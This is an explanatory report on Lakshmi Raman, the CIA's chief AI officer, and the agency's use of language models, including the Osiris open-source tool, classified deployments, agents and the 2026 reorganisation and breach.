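# Lakshmi Raman on the CIA's use of generative AI for open-source intelligence and analysis

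## Lakshmi Raman, her office and her public record

Lakshmi Raman is a career officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) who became the public voice of its artificial intelligence programme as director of AI and chief AI officer. Since 2023 she has described at conferences and in interviews how the agency uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She has often discussed their use in open-source intelligence, where there is far more material than analysts could read unaided.

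Open-source intelligence is drawn from material that anyone can read or buy, such as news, broadcasts, websites and purchased data. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Fortune (2024) described open-source data as "unclassified, public, or commercially available" in its introduction to an interview with Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer. An analyst's conclusions from such material may still be secret.

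The CIA's Open Source Enterprise is responsible for this work, collecting and processing open-source material for all US intelligence agencies. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service gathered and translated world news for half a century before the Open Source Center took over in 2005, with a remit covering print, broadcast and online media. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*, the center took its present name on October 1, 2015, when the CIA moved it into a new Directorate of Digital Innovation. *Juliane Gallina Leaves CIA for Lavrock Ventures* (Host, 2026) reports that Gallina, who later ran that directorate and was Raman's superior, described the CIA as the "functional manager" for open-source intelligence, meaning that it coordinates the discipline for the other agencies.

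### What generative AI added

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. During training, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the fragment that actually came next slightly more probable. After a vast number of passages, those numbers reflect grammar, common facts and how languages correspond to one another. To answer a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

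Gleeson (2023) cautioned in *Artificial Intelligence for Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, that generative AI chatbots mimic human intelligence and do not understand the data. Their answers can still read as if written by someone who understood the question.

The CIA had other kinds of AI long before this. Digital Watch's *CIA’s Lakshmi Raman on integrating AI with intelligence work*, a summary of an interview she gave in mid-2024, dates the start to about 2000 and lists the early fields as natural language processing (software that handles human language), computer vision and video analytics. At a workshop about a year later, Raman traced the agency's involvement with AI and data science only to the 2010s, when its first data scientist began working with the technology. The earlier date may refer to specialised software and the later one to data science as a profession.

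Most of those older tools do one job each. For a foreign television bulletin, a transcription program turns the speech into text, a translation program turns the text into English, and a classifier assigns it to one of a fixed list of topics, such as missile tests. Each output has a narrow form, and a person who knows the language can check it against the input. A language model accepts open-ended instructions. An analyst could ask it what a country's broadcasters had reported about a missile test that week and where their accounts conflicted, and it would compose a new text from many items. The boundary is not sharp, since modern translation programs use closely related methods and language models can translate too. But one system can now take on a wider range of tasks, and checking its output has changed as well, because a summary of fifty articles has no single original to compare it with.

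Raman told Federal News Network in December 2023 that generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, had "caught the intelligence community by storm" in late 2022. She said that sifting everything the agency collects had always been hard, and that officers were now using language models to cluster, search and summarise events in open-source data. Osiris, the Open Source Enterprise's generative AI tool, gives analysts across the US intelligence agencies such functions.

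### Career and office

Raman earned a degree in biology at the University of Illinois and a master's in computer science at the University of Chicago, then joined the CIA in 2002 as a software developer. She moved into management and led large software and data projects. GovConExec's *Lakshmi Raman Delivers Keynote for the POC’s 5th Annual Artificial Intelligence Summit* gives the most exact dates: deputy chief of data science from January 2019, chief from April 2020, and director of AI from November 2021. She said on the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*, that the AI office "stood up in January 2021" to keep a competitive advantage in AI over US adversaries, and she described her job as leading the CIA's AI strategy and its implementation.

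Much of that job has been building shared infrastructure. According to DefenseScoop's *CIA to investigate how generative AI (like ChatGPT) can assist intelligence agencies*, the agency was still creating a common platform for AI services in early 2023. Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* reports that by April 2025 the office had a centralised platform for deploying models and a searchable repository of tools and datasets, and had helped set up an internal AI Learning Center. With a common platform, each team no longer has to build its own computing environment before it can run a model, and the repository lets teams find tools and datasets that colleagues already have. Raman has defended her own post on the same grounds, arguing that without a chief AI officer, adoption could become fragmented, duplicative and less compliant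 with the rules.

Raman told Federal News Network that demand for data scientists at the CIA exceeded the supply. This is another reason the agency teaches AI to its general workforce and senior leaders as well as recruiting specialists. She also mentioned an exchange through which the intelligence agencies share AI models.

Figures for the scale of the CIA's AI work come from Raman's deputy, Israel Soong, not Raman. In a webinar held no later than February 2026, he spoke of hundreds of AI projects and an AI literacy programme that had reached thousands of officers. According to MeriTalk, he also said the agency could sometimes offer users a new model within seven to ten days of its release.

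### The strategy and its fourth pillar

On the podcast Raman set out an AI strategy with three pillars. The first treats AI as an intelligence topic, with the CIA collecting and analysing information on how adversaries use AI and intend to use it. The second treats AI as a "mission enabler" that the agency applies to its own mission and business. The third, governance and evaluation, covers accountability and a process for deciding which tools the agency adopts. Language models for open-source work fall under the second pillar, and Chinese progress in building such models falls under the first.

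She later announced a fourth pillar, which directly supports the CIA's core missions. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* lists these as objective analysis, intelligence collection, covert action at the president's behest and counterintelligence. The new pillar overlaps with the second, but the outlet's summary of the older three describes the second as "improving internal operations through AI" and doesn't mention missions. The CIA thus seems to have moved half of the old second pillar into the new one. Raman described the accompanying shift as one from "democratization", which gives data scientists and developers easy access to AI, to "commoditization", which makes it available all the time so that officers can build it into everyday work.

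### Public appearances

Raman's remarks reflect the agency's move from trials to routine use of generative AI. At an intelligence conference in July 2023, she said of language models, "We are in that exploration and experimentation phase", The Washington Times (2023) reported. A year later, FedScoop reported her account of the agency already using generative AI for open-source triage, the sorting of incoming material by topic and importance. By April 2025, she had described generative tools on the CIA's top secret systems and an Open Source Enterprise tool available to every US intelligence agency, according to The Washington Times (2025).

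| Date | Occasion | Main message | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Potomac Officers Club AI summit, Virginia | The CIA will explore tools like ChatGPT in "a disciplined way" | DefenseScoop |
| July 14, 2023 | Intelligence and National Security Summit, Maryland | Work on language models is still exploratory | The Washington Times |
| December 2023 | Interview on *The Federal Drive* | Models help manage open-source data and augment analysts without replacing them | Federal News Network |
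| March 28, 2024 | *The Langley Files* podcast | Three pillars; language models already support the open-source mission | CIA |
| June 2024 | Amazon Web Services (AWS) summit | Generative AI is in use for open-source triage | FedScoop |
| Mid-2024 | TechCrunch interview | Generative AI helps with triage, search and countering analytic bias | Digital Watch |
| April 11, 2025 | Vanderbilt University security summit | AI is a "strategic necessity"; generative tools run on top secret systems | The Washington Times |
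| June 10, 2025 | AWS summit, Washington | AI agents are promising, but people must keep the decisions | FedScoop |
| 2025, after the June summit | GovCIO AI Building Blocks Workshop, Washington | A fourth pillar ties AI to the core missions | GovCIO Media & Research |

GovCIO gave the day of its workshop only as "Tuesday", and judging by the order of its posts, the story came after its coverage of the June 2025 AWS summit. The podcast was released on March 28, 2024, as listed in the CIA's *Spies Supercharged* (2024), but it was probably recorded around January. In it, Raman placed a presidential order on AI "three months ago", and President Biden signed that order in October 2023.

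The table is incomplete. GovConExec billed Raman as the closing keynote speaker at another Potomac Officers Club summit, on March 21, 2024. She also discussed use cases, the workforce and governance that year in a FedScoop podcast, *An interview with the CIA's head of AI*.

### Whether she still holds the post

Public sources don't show whether Raman is still the CIA's AI chief as of December 2026. Her last known public appearance was at the GovCIO workshop, and there are no known reports that she has left or been replaced.

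The people and the organisation around Raman have changed. Mulchandani left on June 21, 2025, as MeriTalk reported, and Gallina had joined a venture capital firm by the end of January 2026. On June 30, 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, announced that the Directorate of Digital Innovation had become a Directorate of Mission Systems without open-source duties. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), Ratcliffe did not name Raman or say where the Open Source Enterprise now belongs.

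Other officials have meanwhile spoken publicly about the CIA's use of AI. The most prominent is the deputy director, Michael Ellis, whose speech of April 9, 2026 is the subject of Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Because this statement is his and came months after Raman's last known remarks, it cannot fill gaps in what she said about earlier systems.

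### What kind of evidence this is

Nearly everything known of Raman's views comes from short remarks by a serving official who could discuss only what her agency was willing to make public. The settings were mostly friendly. AWS, which sells cloud computing to governments, hosted two of the summits where she spoke, and its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, shared the stage with her in June 2025. Such audiences want to know what the CIA might buy and how to work with it, and they have less reason to press her on how often a summary is wrong.

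The podcast is the fullest source because the CIA published a transcript that includes both questions and answers. The agency also produced the podcast, with CIA officers as hosts. When one host asked whether AI might someday help an analyst catch a threat that a human alone would miss, Raman replied that "AI plus a human" would outpace current work, and the host responded, "Spies supercharged."

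Most of the rest reached the public through trade reporters, who quoted a few sentences and paraphrased around them. Even direct quotations can be inexact, as two accounts of the Vanderbilt talk show. The Washington Times quotes Raman as saying that the agency knows when it is important "to have a human in the loop, to apply human-machine teaming". Vanderbilt University's version of the sentence omits the second phrase without marking the cut. The difference is unimportant here, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording of a remark that only one outlet reported.

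Counting articles also overstates how often Raman has spoken publicly. *CIA Artificial Intelligence Chief Lakshmi Raman Talks Leveraging Tech* (Bennet, 2024), published in May, draws on the Federal News Network interview from the previous December and ends by inviting readers to register for a summit that had taken place in March. Judged by its headline alone, it could be mistaken for a new statement.

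These sources are good evidence of what the CIA chose to announce and roughly when, but they offer very little evidence of how well its AI performs. Raman said at the June 2025 summit that the agency had seen "measurable increases in productivity" from AI. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* gives no figure, task or baseline for this claim.

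## How Osiris processes open-source material

Osiris turns a continuous flow of news, broadcasts and other public or purchased material into short summaries of events, and analysts can ask its chatbot for more detail. The CIA has not published the tool's design. Officials have mentioned most of the steps in passing, so this section's explanations of how each step probably works are based on general knowledge of language technology.

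### Announcement, launch and name

Randy Nixon, director of the Open Source Enterprise, described the tool to Bloomberg shortly before its launch. In *CIA Builds Own ChaptGPT Style AI Tool in Rivalry With China* (Martin and Manson, 2023), he said the volume of collected material had become daunting and "at times unusable for our consumers". The tool would push relevant items to analysts, group and summarise them, and show the original source of each piece of information. Users could then ask it questions and get answers that also cited sources. All 18 US intelligence agencies would have access, but the public and policymakers would not, so policymakers would receive the tool's output through analysts.

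The Open Source Enterprise launched its platform within days. In *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*, published in the CIA's journal, Daniel Richard, a senior official in the Directorate of Digital Innovation, dates the launch to the end of fiscal 2023, which closed on September 30. He writes that the platform offers the CIA and the other agencies events and summaries that generative AI has selected from the unit's worldwide collection.

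Neither Nixon nor Richard named the tool. The name "Osiris" appears in a May 2024 Associated Press (AP) interview with Nand Mulchandani, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024). It was the reporter who used the name, asking whether Osiris was the only large language model the CIA used at enterprise scale. Mulchandani answered that it was the only one the agency had disclosed, so Nixon's tool, Richard's platform and Osiris are very likely the same. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Jennifer Ewbank, who led the Directorate of Digital Innovation until early 2024, also credits the Open Source Enterprise with developing the platform.

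Bajak's (2024) longer AP report, *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, came out three days after the interview. Bajak reported that Osiris had thousands of users and ran on several models from different commercial providers, which Mulchandani would not name. Mulchandani said the CIA was trying all the major models without committing to any, because the best one kept changing. Each time the CIA replaces a model, earlier accuracy tests become less useful for judging how reliable Osiris is.

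Raman's remarks match the tool's functions, but in no known quotation does she call it Osiris. Reports of her remarks in December 2023, June 2024 and April 2025 do not include the name. She may have discussed the tool with TechCrunch in mid-2024, after AP had made the name public.

### Which steps officials have named

In a December 2023 interview with Federal News Network, Raman discussed clustering, search and summary, which she said also made it easier to "delve deeper when needed". At the AWS summit in June 2024, she added translation and transcription as part of content triage, according to MeriTalk. She was referring to the CIA's data in general and discussed open-source collection separately. Ewbank explicitly cites Osiris as the most vivid example of the agency's use of AI for triage, translation and transcription.

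The table shows who has named each step. The inputs, the outputs and the order are a general reconstruction.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Broadcasts, websites, news, purchased data | Stored items with source and date | Nixon; Richard |
| Transcription and translation | Speech, video, foreign-language text | English text | Raman (June 2024); Mulchandani; Ewbank |
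| Sorting | Every processed item | A shortlist by topic and importance | Raman (June 2024); Ewbank |
| Clustering | The shortlist | One group of items per event | Raman (December 2023); Nixon |
| Summary | One group of items | A short text with annotations | Raman (December 2023); Nixon; Mulchandani; Ewbank |
| Search | A question or phrase | A ranked list of items | Raman (both dates) |
| Sourced answers | A question and the passages found for it | A written answer with links | Nixon |

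### Collection, transcription and translation

Collection software records broadcasts, fetches web pages and takes in data feeds. It typically removes advertisements and exact duplicates, then stores each item with its source, date and language. The main failure at this stage is missing material, because later steps cannot recover information from a provincial newspaper the software does not collect or a post that a website deletes before the software's next visit.

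CIA officials have differed in emphasis on how much to collect. Nixon told Bloomberg that collection could keep growing, limited only by cost. Richard wrote a year later that the agency should not try to collect everything but be "ruthless" in choosing material that offers unique insight. The choice affects every later stage because each irrelevant item is another chance for the sorting program to make a mistake.

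Transcription and translation come next. A transcription program divides a recording into short stretches of sound and computes the most probable sequence of words. A translation program then generates the English sentence that best fits the original. Mulchandani said the CIA handles large amounts of foreign-language material, including video, with AI tools other than language models, so Osiris's language model probably receives text that other programs have prepared. Ewbank likewise described the material the model summarises as the product of AI-powered workflows.

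Machine transcription and translation often have trouble with names, numbers, dialects and negations. A transcript that drops the word "not" can turn a denial into an admission and still read well in English. If the program spells a general's name in an unusual way, a later search for that general may miss the item. A good system keeps the recording or original text attached to the translation so that someone who knows the language can check it.

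### Sorting, and what it hides

A sorting program scores each item on how closely it matches a topic and how important it appears. Items above a chosen threshold go to the analyst, and the rest stay in the archive. Before Osiris, the CIA used simpler alerting software. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the agency, told AP that this software could alert analysts outside working hours that something needed their attention, without revealing what.

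Even an accurate sorter can flag more irrelevant items than relevant ones. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 items arrive in a day and 500 of them matter. The sorter finds 95% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 475 items that matter and 995 that don't.

- It passes on 475 of the 500 important items (500 × 0.95).
- It also passes on 995 unimportant ones (99,500 × 0.01).
- The analysts therefore receive 1,470 items, about a third of which matter.
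- The other 25 important items stay among the 98,530 that the sorter rejected.

Analysts have 1,470 items to read instead of 100,000. They can correct the 995 false alarms as they read, but even a careful reviewer won't find the 25 misses by reading only the sorter's output.

Checking a random sample of the rejected items is unlikely to reveal important ones, since about three in four samples of 1,000 would contain none. Reviewers would find more by checking items that scored just below the threshold, or by starting from events they learned of in other ways and checking whether the sorter had passed on the early reports.

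Lowering the threshold reduces misses but gives analysts more to read. If a looser setting found 99% of the important items but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would miss only 5 important items, and analysts would receive 5,470 items in total. Collecting more material also adds to their reading. If the daily intake doubled to 200,000 and still contained only 500 important items, the original sorter would pass on 2,470, of which fewer than one in five would matter.

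The sorter can miss 25 items without missing 25 events. If twenty outlets report a coup, for example, it will almost certainly catch some of the reports. It is more likely to miss an event entirely when the only source is a single local post, or when the reports are of a kind it systematically misses, such as those about a new weapon with an unfamiliar name or those in a language that the translation program handles badly.

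### Clustering and summary

Clustering groups reports of the same event so that an analyst does not have to read each one separately. A common method uses a model to convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The model is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Software then groups texts whose embeddings and dates are close.

In another invented case, twelve items report an explosion at a port. Nine are rewritten versions of a single news agency dispatch that puts the death toll at four. Two local broadcasters say forty people died, and the government says nobody did. A clustering program might correctly put all twelve items in one group, but the size of the group would overstate how many sources agree, because nine of the items come from the same dispatch. The program could also merge the explosion with a fire at the same port a day later,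 or split it into two events because the government called it a "technical incident".

To summarise the group, a language model receives the text of the items and an instruction, then generates a shorter text. Mulchandani called summarisation the CIA's main use of language models. He said the summaries gave analysts a view of sentiment and global trends, and that analysts then "dig into specifics".

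A summary of the port reports could be accurate and still leave out something important. "An explosion at the port killed four people" matches most of the reports but omits the conflict over whether the toll was four or forty, which may be what the analyst most needs to know. If the figure of forty came from a transcription error, the analyst could discover it only by checking the original recording. A model can also make up details, which is known as hallucination.

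Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, argued in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that any question worth an analyst's time involves incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory information. He compared the job to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different puzzle. A summariser that hides contradictions would remove some of the evidence that an adversary had tampered with the information.

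Links to sources are the main safeguard officials have described. AP called Osiris's summaries "annotated", and Mulchandani said analysts had to be able to mark with complete certainty where information came from. Links let an analyst check what a summary contains but are less useful for finding what it omits, since an omitted report may have no link.

### Search and follow-up questions

Search in ordinary language can use the same embeddings. The software converts the analyst's phrase into numbers and ranks stored items by how close their embeddings are to those numbers. A search for "accidents at naval facilities" could then find the port explosion even if no report used those words, whereas a keyword search would miss it. But the software may also rank a loosely related item above an exact match, so many systems combine the two methods. An empty result is hard to interpret because it may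 mean that nothing happened, that the collection has a gap, or that a poor translation kept the search from finding a relevant item.

Nixon also wanted the machines to push material to analysts without waiting for a search, and Richard described the platform as "tailored". This saves time for someone who follows one country closely. Depending on how the software selects material, it may also keep showing analysts the subjects they already follow, so they could miss developments outside them.

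The usual way to produce answers with sources is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the collection for passages relevant to the question, puts the best matches in the model's prompt with a label on each, and instructs the model to answer from those passages and cite the labels. The software then turns the labels in the model's answer into links. The CIA has not said that Osiris works this way, but the method fits Nixon's description.

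Suppose the analyst asks who reported forty deaths at the port. The search should find the two local broadcasters, and the answer should link to both. If the search returns only versions of the agency dispatch, the model may answer that no outlet gave that figure. It may also add claims that aren't in the retrieved passages, or attach a genuine link to a claim that the source does not support. The last error is easy to overlook because the link makes the claim look checked, so the analyst has to open the source and compare the two.

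The software has to use the previous exchange to interpret follow-up questions. If the analyst asks "What did the navy say?", it must infer that the analyst means the navy's account of this explosion. If it infers the wrong meaning, it gives a well-sourced answer to a different question.

Ewbank says users can also question assumptions and explore alternative scenarios with the chatbot. Sources can support the facts in a scenario but cannot confirm a scenario that has not happened, so an analyst has to judge such an answer by its reasoning. Ewbank stresses that Osiris helps specialists make sense of the material and does not produce analytic products, the finished assessments that agencies send to policymakers.

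### What officials have not disclosed

The officials who have described Osiris have not given error rates for any of these steps, such as how often the sorter misses important items, a summary misstates its sources or a cited source fails to support an answer. The languages covered, the number of items processed each day and the models used for each function are also undisclosed. No independent test of the tool is publicly known.

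Officials have instead offered praise and user numbers. Mulchandani called Osiris "an absolute home run". Richard wrote that commercial AI "thought leaders" had counted the Open Source Enterprise's work among the best uses of language models, but he did not name them or say what they had examined. Osiris has thousands of users, but people can adopt a tool because it saves time even if its mistakes are hard to see.

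AP did report figures for a different system. In a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, the contractor Rhombus Power searched open-source data for Chinese fentanyl traffickers on behalf of US agencies. It found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade than human-only analysis had. Generative AI wrote the evidence summaries. The figures suggest that AI can greatly widen a search, but they do not measure how many of the additional people and companies were wrongly flagged, or how well Osiris performs.

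Amelia Favere, who worked at the Open Source Enterprise and its predecessor for 15 years, wrote in *Debating Open Source* (Favere, 2024) that AI-enabled open-source work attracts attention as a "shiny object" and deserves "healthy skepticism". She said practitioners were still debating how much preparation the data needed before other agencies could use it, and whether their craft should centre on data analysis or on knowledge of media, languages and history. The second question matters for Osiris because someone who knows a country's press is more likely to notice when a summary leaves something out.

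### The 2026 reorganisation and the November breach

When Richard wrote in 2024, the Directorate of Digital Innovation was defending its control of the Open Source Enterprise. Some outsiders wanted to give open-source work to private companies, and others wanted a separate agency for it. Richard replied that a major change would take time and energy from the mission, and that just settling roles and building new structures would take six months to a year.

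The CIA made such a change in 2026, when it removed open-source work from the directorate. According to Ratcliffe, the renamed Directorate of Mission Systems concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that offensive cyber work went to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, but gives no destination for open-source work. It is not publicly known where the Open Source Enterprise now sits, and it is unclear whether it has kept its name.

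It is also uncertain whether Osiris is still in use. The latest known official statement that the tool was in service came from Raman in April 2025. According to The Washington Times, she said it helped officers benefit from commercially available information much faster than they could by hand.

In November 2026, hackers broke into a system for analysing open-source material shared by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, cites a person familiar with the breach who said that it had caused a disruption but that the exposure was limited and did not involve classified information. Backus and Miller (2026), in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, add that it was unclear who was responsible or how they got in. Neither article names the system,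 so it is unclear whether it was Osiris.

The breach shows that any such tool carries a security risk, even when everything in it is public. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that analysts' searches could reveal US intelligence priorities and blind spots. He added that these networks are hard to secure because they need to stay connected to the public internet. A chatbot's records could reveal more than a list of search terms, since analysts type full questions and often explain what they are trying to find out.

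## Language models in analysts' work on classified systems

*CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person who said the November breach had not affected classified systems. Analysts use those separate systems to combine public material with reports from spies, intercepted messages and satellite images. Raman has described several uses for language models there, most of which help an analyst write, search or test an argument.

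### From possible uses to working tools

On a conference panel in July 2023, Raman raised two uses as open questions, Federal News Network reported. She asked whether generative AI could "create a first draft of something we could potentially edit" and how officers might put questions to a set of documents. By March 2024 the agency was further ahead with public material than with other material. Raman said on the CIA's podcast that month that language models were already supporting the open-source mission, but that the agency was still "continuing to think about" how generative AI could help officers with search, ideas and critical thinking. In June 2024 she listed search, writing assistance and brainstorming, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Leaning on AI for Data Triage, Open Source Collection*, but didn't say which of them officers already had.

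By April 2025, Raman was describing "a lot of work" on the agency's "top secret fabric", its top secret network. The uses she named were summaries, search, help with ideas, and counter-assumptions to analysts' arguments. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the CIA had already deployed generative tools on that network, a slightly stronger claim than her quoted words. She didn't say how many people used them.

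Raman's April 2025 list doesn't include drafting. She introduced the list with "areas like", so it may have been incomplete, but her known remarks don't establish that analysts were using language models to draft text on top secret systems by then.

### Drafting and questioning documents

An officer gives the model notes, source reports and instructions on format, then edits the draft it produces. This probably works best when the format is fixed and the officer already knows the facts, as when turning meeting notes into a routine message. An intelligence assessment is harder to draft this way because words such as "probably" and "almost certainly" express a considered level of confidence, and a model may use one because it fits the sentence. An editor can also easily polish the draft without noticing what evidence it leaves out.

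CIA analysts must show the source material behind their conclusions. On the podcast, Juliane Gallina, then Raman's superior, called tracing newly generated text back to its sources "a broad challenge".

An officer can question a set of documents using the same retrieval method that probably underlies Osiris. With classified files, however, the search software must exclude documents the officer is not allowed to read, since a security clearance does not grant access to every secret report. It has to do this before the model receives any text, because a model cannot reliably withhold what is in its prompt.

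The method also fails on some questions. Suppose an analyst has 400 reports and the software passes the 20 most relevant passages to the model. The model may answer "What did the general say about the border?" well. But if the analyst asks how many reports mention the general, the model can count at most 20, even if the true number is 150. To get a correct count, software must check all 400 reports.

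### Arguing against an assessment

Analysts have long tested their conclusions by listing their assumptions or asking a colleague to play devil's advocate. A language model can produce a first round of objections in under a minute, even to a draft the author is not ready to show anyone.

In an invented case, an analyst writes: "The president will probably hold the May election on schedule. The electoral commission has printed the ballots, and he has twice promised not to delay." She asks the model for counter-arguments and gets three:

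- Printed ballots show what the commission expects, but the president may be able to postpone the vote without its consent.
- He may have made the promises to satisfy foreign lenders, and could drop them once the lenders have paid.
- The constitutional court has too few judges to certify a result, which gives him a legal excuse for delay.

The analyst already knew the first point. The second leads her to check a loan agreement, where she finds that the last payment is due in April, a month before the vote. She lowers her confidence and notes the payment date as a time to watch for a change of tone. The third is false because the court filled its vacancies in January. She discards it after a few minutes of checking.

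The same false claim would do more damage in a summary of forty legal reports. The analyst would be reading the summary to avoid reading the reports, so she would have little reason to check the claim, and it could enter her assessment as a fact. She would have to investigate a counter-argument before using it, so three counter-arguments can be worth generating even if only one is good, whereas a summary with one false statement in three would be worthless.

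Bad suggestions still take time to rule out. A list of objections that misses an assessment's real weakness is worse, because it may leave the analyst more confident than before. A model will also produce objections to a sound assessment if asked, so a long list is not evidence that the assessment is weak.

### Putting a model on an air-gapped network

Most intelligence systems are air-gapped, or kept separate from the internet. Raman said in July 2023 that the CIA still had to "work on and optimize" how it integrated language models with such systems. Analysts cannot use a public chatbot for secret work, because each question travels over the internet to the supplier's data centre and could itself reveal secrets.

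The agency therefore has to bring the model to the data. Typically, a supplier delivers the model and the software that runs it, security staff inspect them, and engineers install them on powerful servers inside the classified network. They then connect the model to the agency's databases, search tools and access controls. Each new version has to go through much of this again.

An isolated model also goes out of date. Jason Wang of the National Security Agency said on a panel that day that a language model's output would be "four to six months old", because training is too expensive to repeat constantly. Retrieval eases this problem because the software can add the latest reports to the prompt without retraining the model.

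Slow purchasing has added to the delay. Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that, before he became director, acquiring a new technology for the whole agency took up to 24 months, followed by at least nine months of security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a conference that it had done so more than 400 times by September (Otto, 2026, *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*). These figures cover all kinds of technology. When Raman's deputy spoke of offering some models within seven to ten days of release, he was probably referring to suppliers whose products the agency had already approved.

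### Buying, building and sharing

The CIA both buys commercial AI and builds its own. Raman told the GovCIO Media & Research workshop that the agency needed industry partnerships and had to bring in new products "as quickly as possible". On the podcast she described in-house specialists who prepare data, train models and add AI to the applications officers use every day. It makes sense to buy tools for general tasks, such as summarising, and to build them for needs few other customers share, such as the agency's own report formats. Osiris is an in-house tool that runs on commercial models.

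The agency could also buy a model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on agency documents. Interim guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in November 2024 makes this harder than simply buying a model. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that the guidance does not treat buying a commercial model as "collection" of the data behind it. But an agency that fine-tunes a model on data covered by the intelligence rules must apply the traditional requirements, including those on how long it may keep the data. Feldman objects that those rules assume separate records that someone can tag, search and delete, whereas training turns records into statistical weights. The agency may therefore be unable to remove all trace of a report from a fine-tuned model. This is a practical argument for retrieval, which leaves the documents in a database,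 where the agency can delete them.

Ellis said in April 2026 that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI, and that it wanted to buy from several vendors, Defense One reported. He did not name Anthropic, whose limits on military and surveillance uses had led the president to order federal agencies to phase out its tools. Replacing a supplier is easier when the documents, search software and access controls are separate from the model.

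Raman also told the June 2024 summit that the agency needed "foundational capabilities" for deploying and cataloguing models and working on training datasets. A good catalogue records each model's purpose, version, training data and test results. If someone later finds false documents in a dataset, the catalogue shows which models were trained on it. It also helps testers avoid evaluating a model on documents from its training data, which would inflate its score.

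Sharing extends beyond the CIA through a scheme that ExecutiveGov (2023) calls the Intelligence Community AI Model Exchange. Raman told Federal News Network that it lets agencies share capabilities and encourages trust and transparency between them. An agency that needs a translation model for a rare dialect might find that another has already built one. It would still have to test the model on its own material, because a model that handles printed documents well may do badly with transcripts of phone calls.

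### Agents for office work first

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools and databases. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes a request, such as a database search. Other software runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step.

In June 2025, Raman named agents as the AI trend that most excited her. In FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA?* (2025), she suggested that they could help with office work, such as supporting the agency's help desk and filling out forms for an employee to check and submit. She also saw "tremendous potential" in longer workflows that draw on several databases, but wanted a person "at the crucial step" to review the work.

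FedScoop noted that Raman did not connect agents to mission applications. She mentioned "cognitive aids" but did not explain the term. Two months earlier, at Vanderbilt, she had imagined AI assistants that could help analysts work through reporting from thousands of sources "with all modalities", meaning text, images, sound and other forms. According to Vanderbilt University, she also discussed how generative AI might help produce hypotheses in the future. She did not say when any of this might happen.

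### Ellis's timetable

Ellis did give dates when he spoke on April 9, 2026, at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security.

| Subject | Raman, April and June 2025 | Ellis, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for analysts | Summary, search, ideas and counter-assumptions on top secret systems; broader assistants at some future date | AI "coworkers" in all analytic platforms within a couple of years |
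| Agents | Help desks, forms and multi-step office workflows | Officers managing teams of agents within a decade |
| Role of people | Review at the crucial step; people make the decisions | People make the "key decisions" |
| Scale | No figure | More than 300 AI projects in 2025 |

Politico's story on the speech, reposted by Simple News Channel as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), describes the agency as testing 300 projects, including some for translation and processing large datasets, so the count may include work that never entered regular use.

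Ellis said the coworkers "won't do the thinking" for analysts but would help them draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, which are the rules on sourcing, uncertainty, alternatives and objectivity. Key judgments are an assessment's main conclusions and may be all a busy policymaker reads. Software could fairly easily check whether a draft describes its sources or mentions an alternative explanation, but it is much harder to check whether the draft weighs that alternative fairly.

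The employee in Raman's example sees every completed form before it goes out. In Ellis's ten-year vision, in which AI is an "autonomous mission partner", an officer managing a team of agents might see only part of their work.

### The first AI-generated report

In the same speech Ellis disclosed the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report, and published accounts disagree about how much people contributed to it:

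- Defense One reported only that AI had generated the report.
- Politico called the report "autonomous", in the reporter's words and not in a quotation. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, made it "fully autonomous".
- Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went furthest, with "without human involvement", but offered no quotation from Ellis to support this.
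- The event's host called the report "AI-assisted" in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*.

None of these accounts quotes Ellis on human involvement in the report. His remark about people making key decisions concerned future work. According to a longer version of the Defense One story, humans would "still be looped into the process", but that refers to the coworkers. The accounts therefore support neither the claim that nobody was involved nor the claim that an officer reviewed the report before it went out. SCSP posted videos of the summit, which are a better source for his wording than any of the written accounts.

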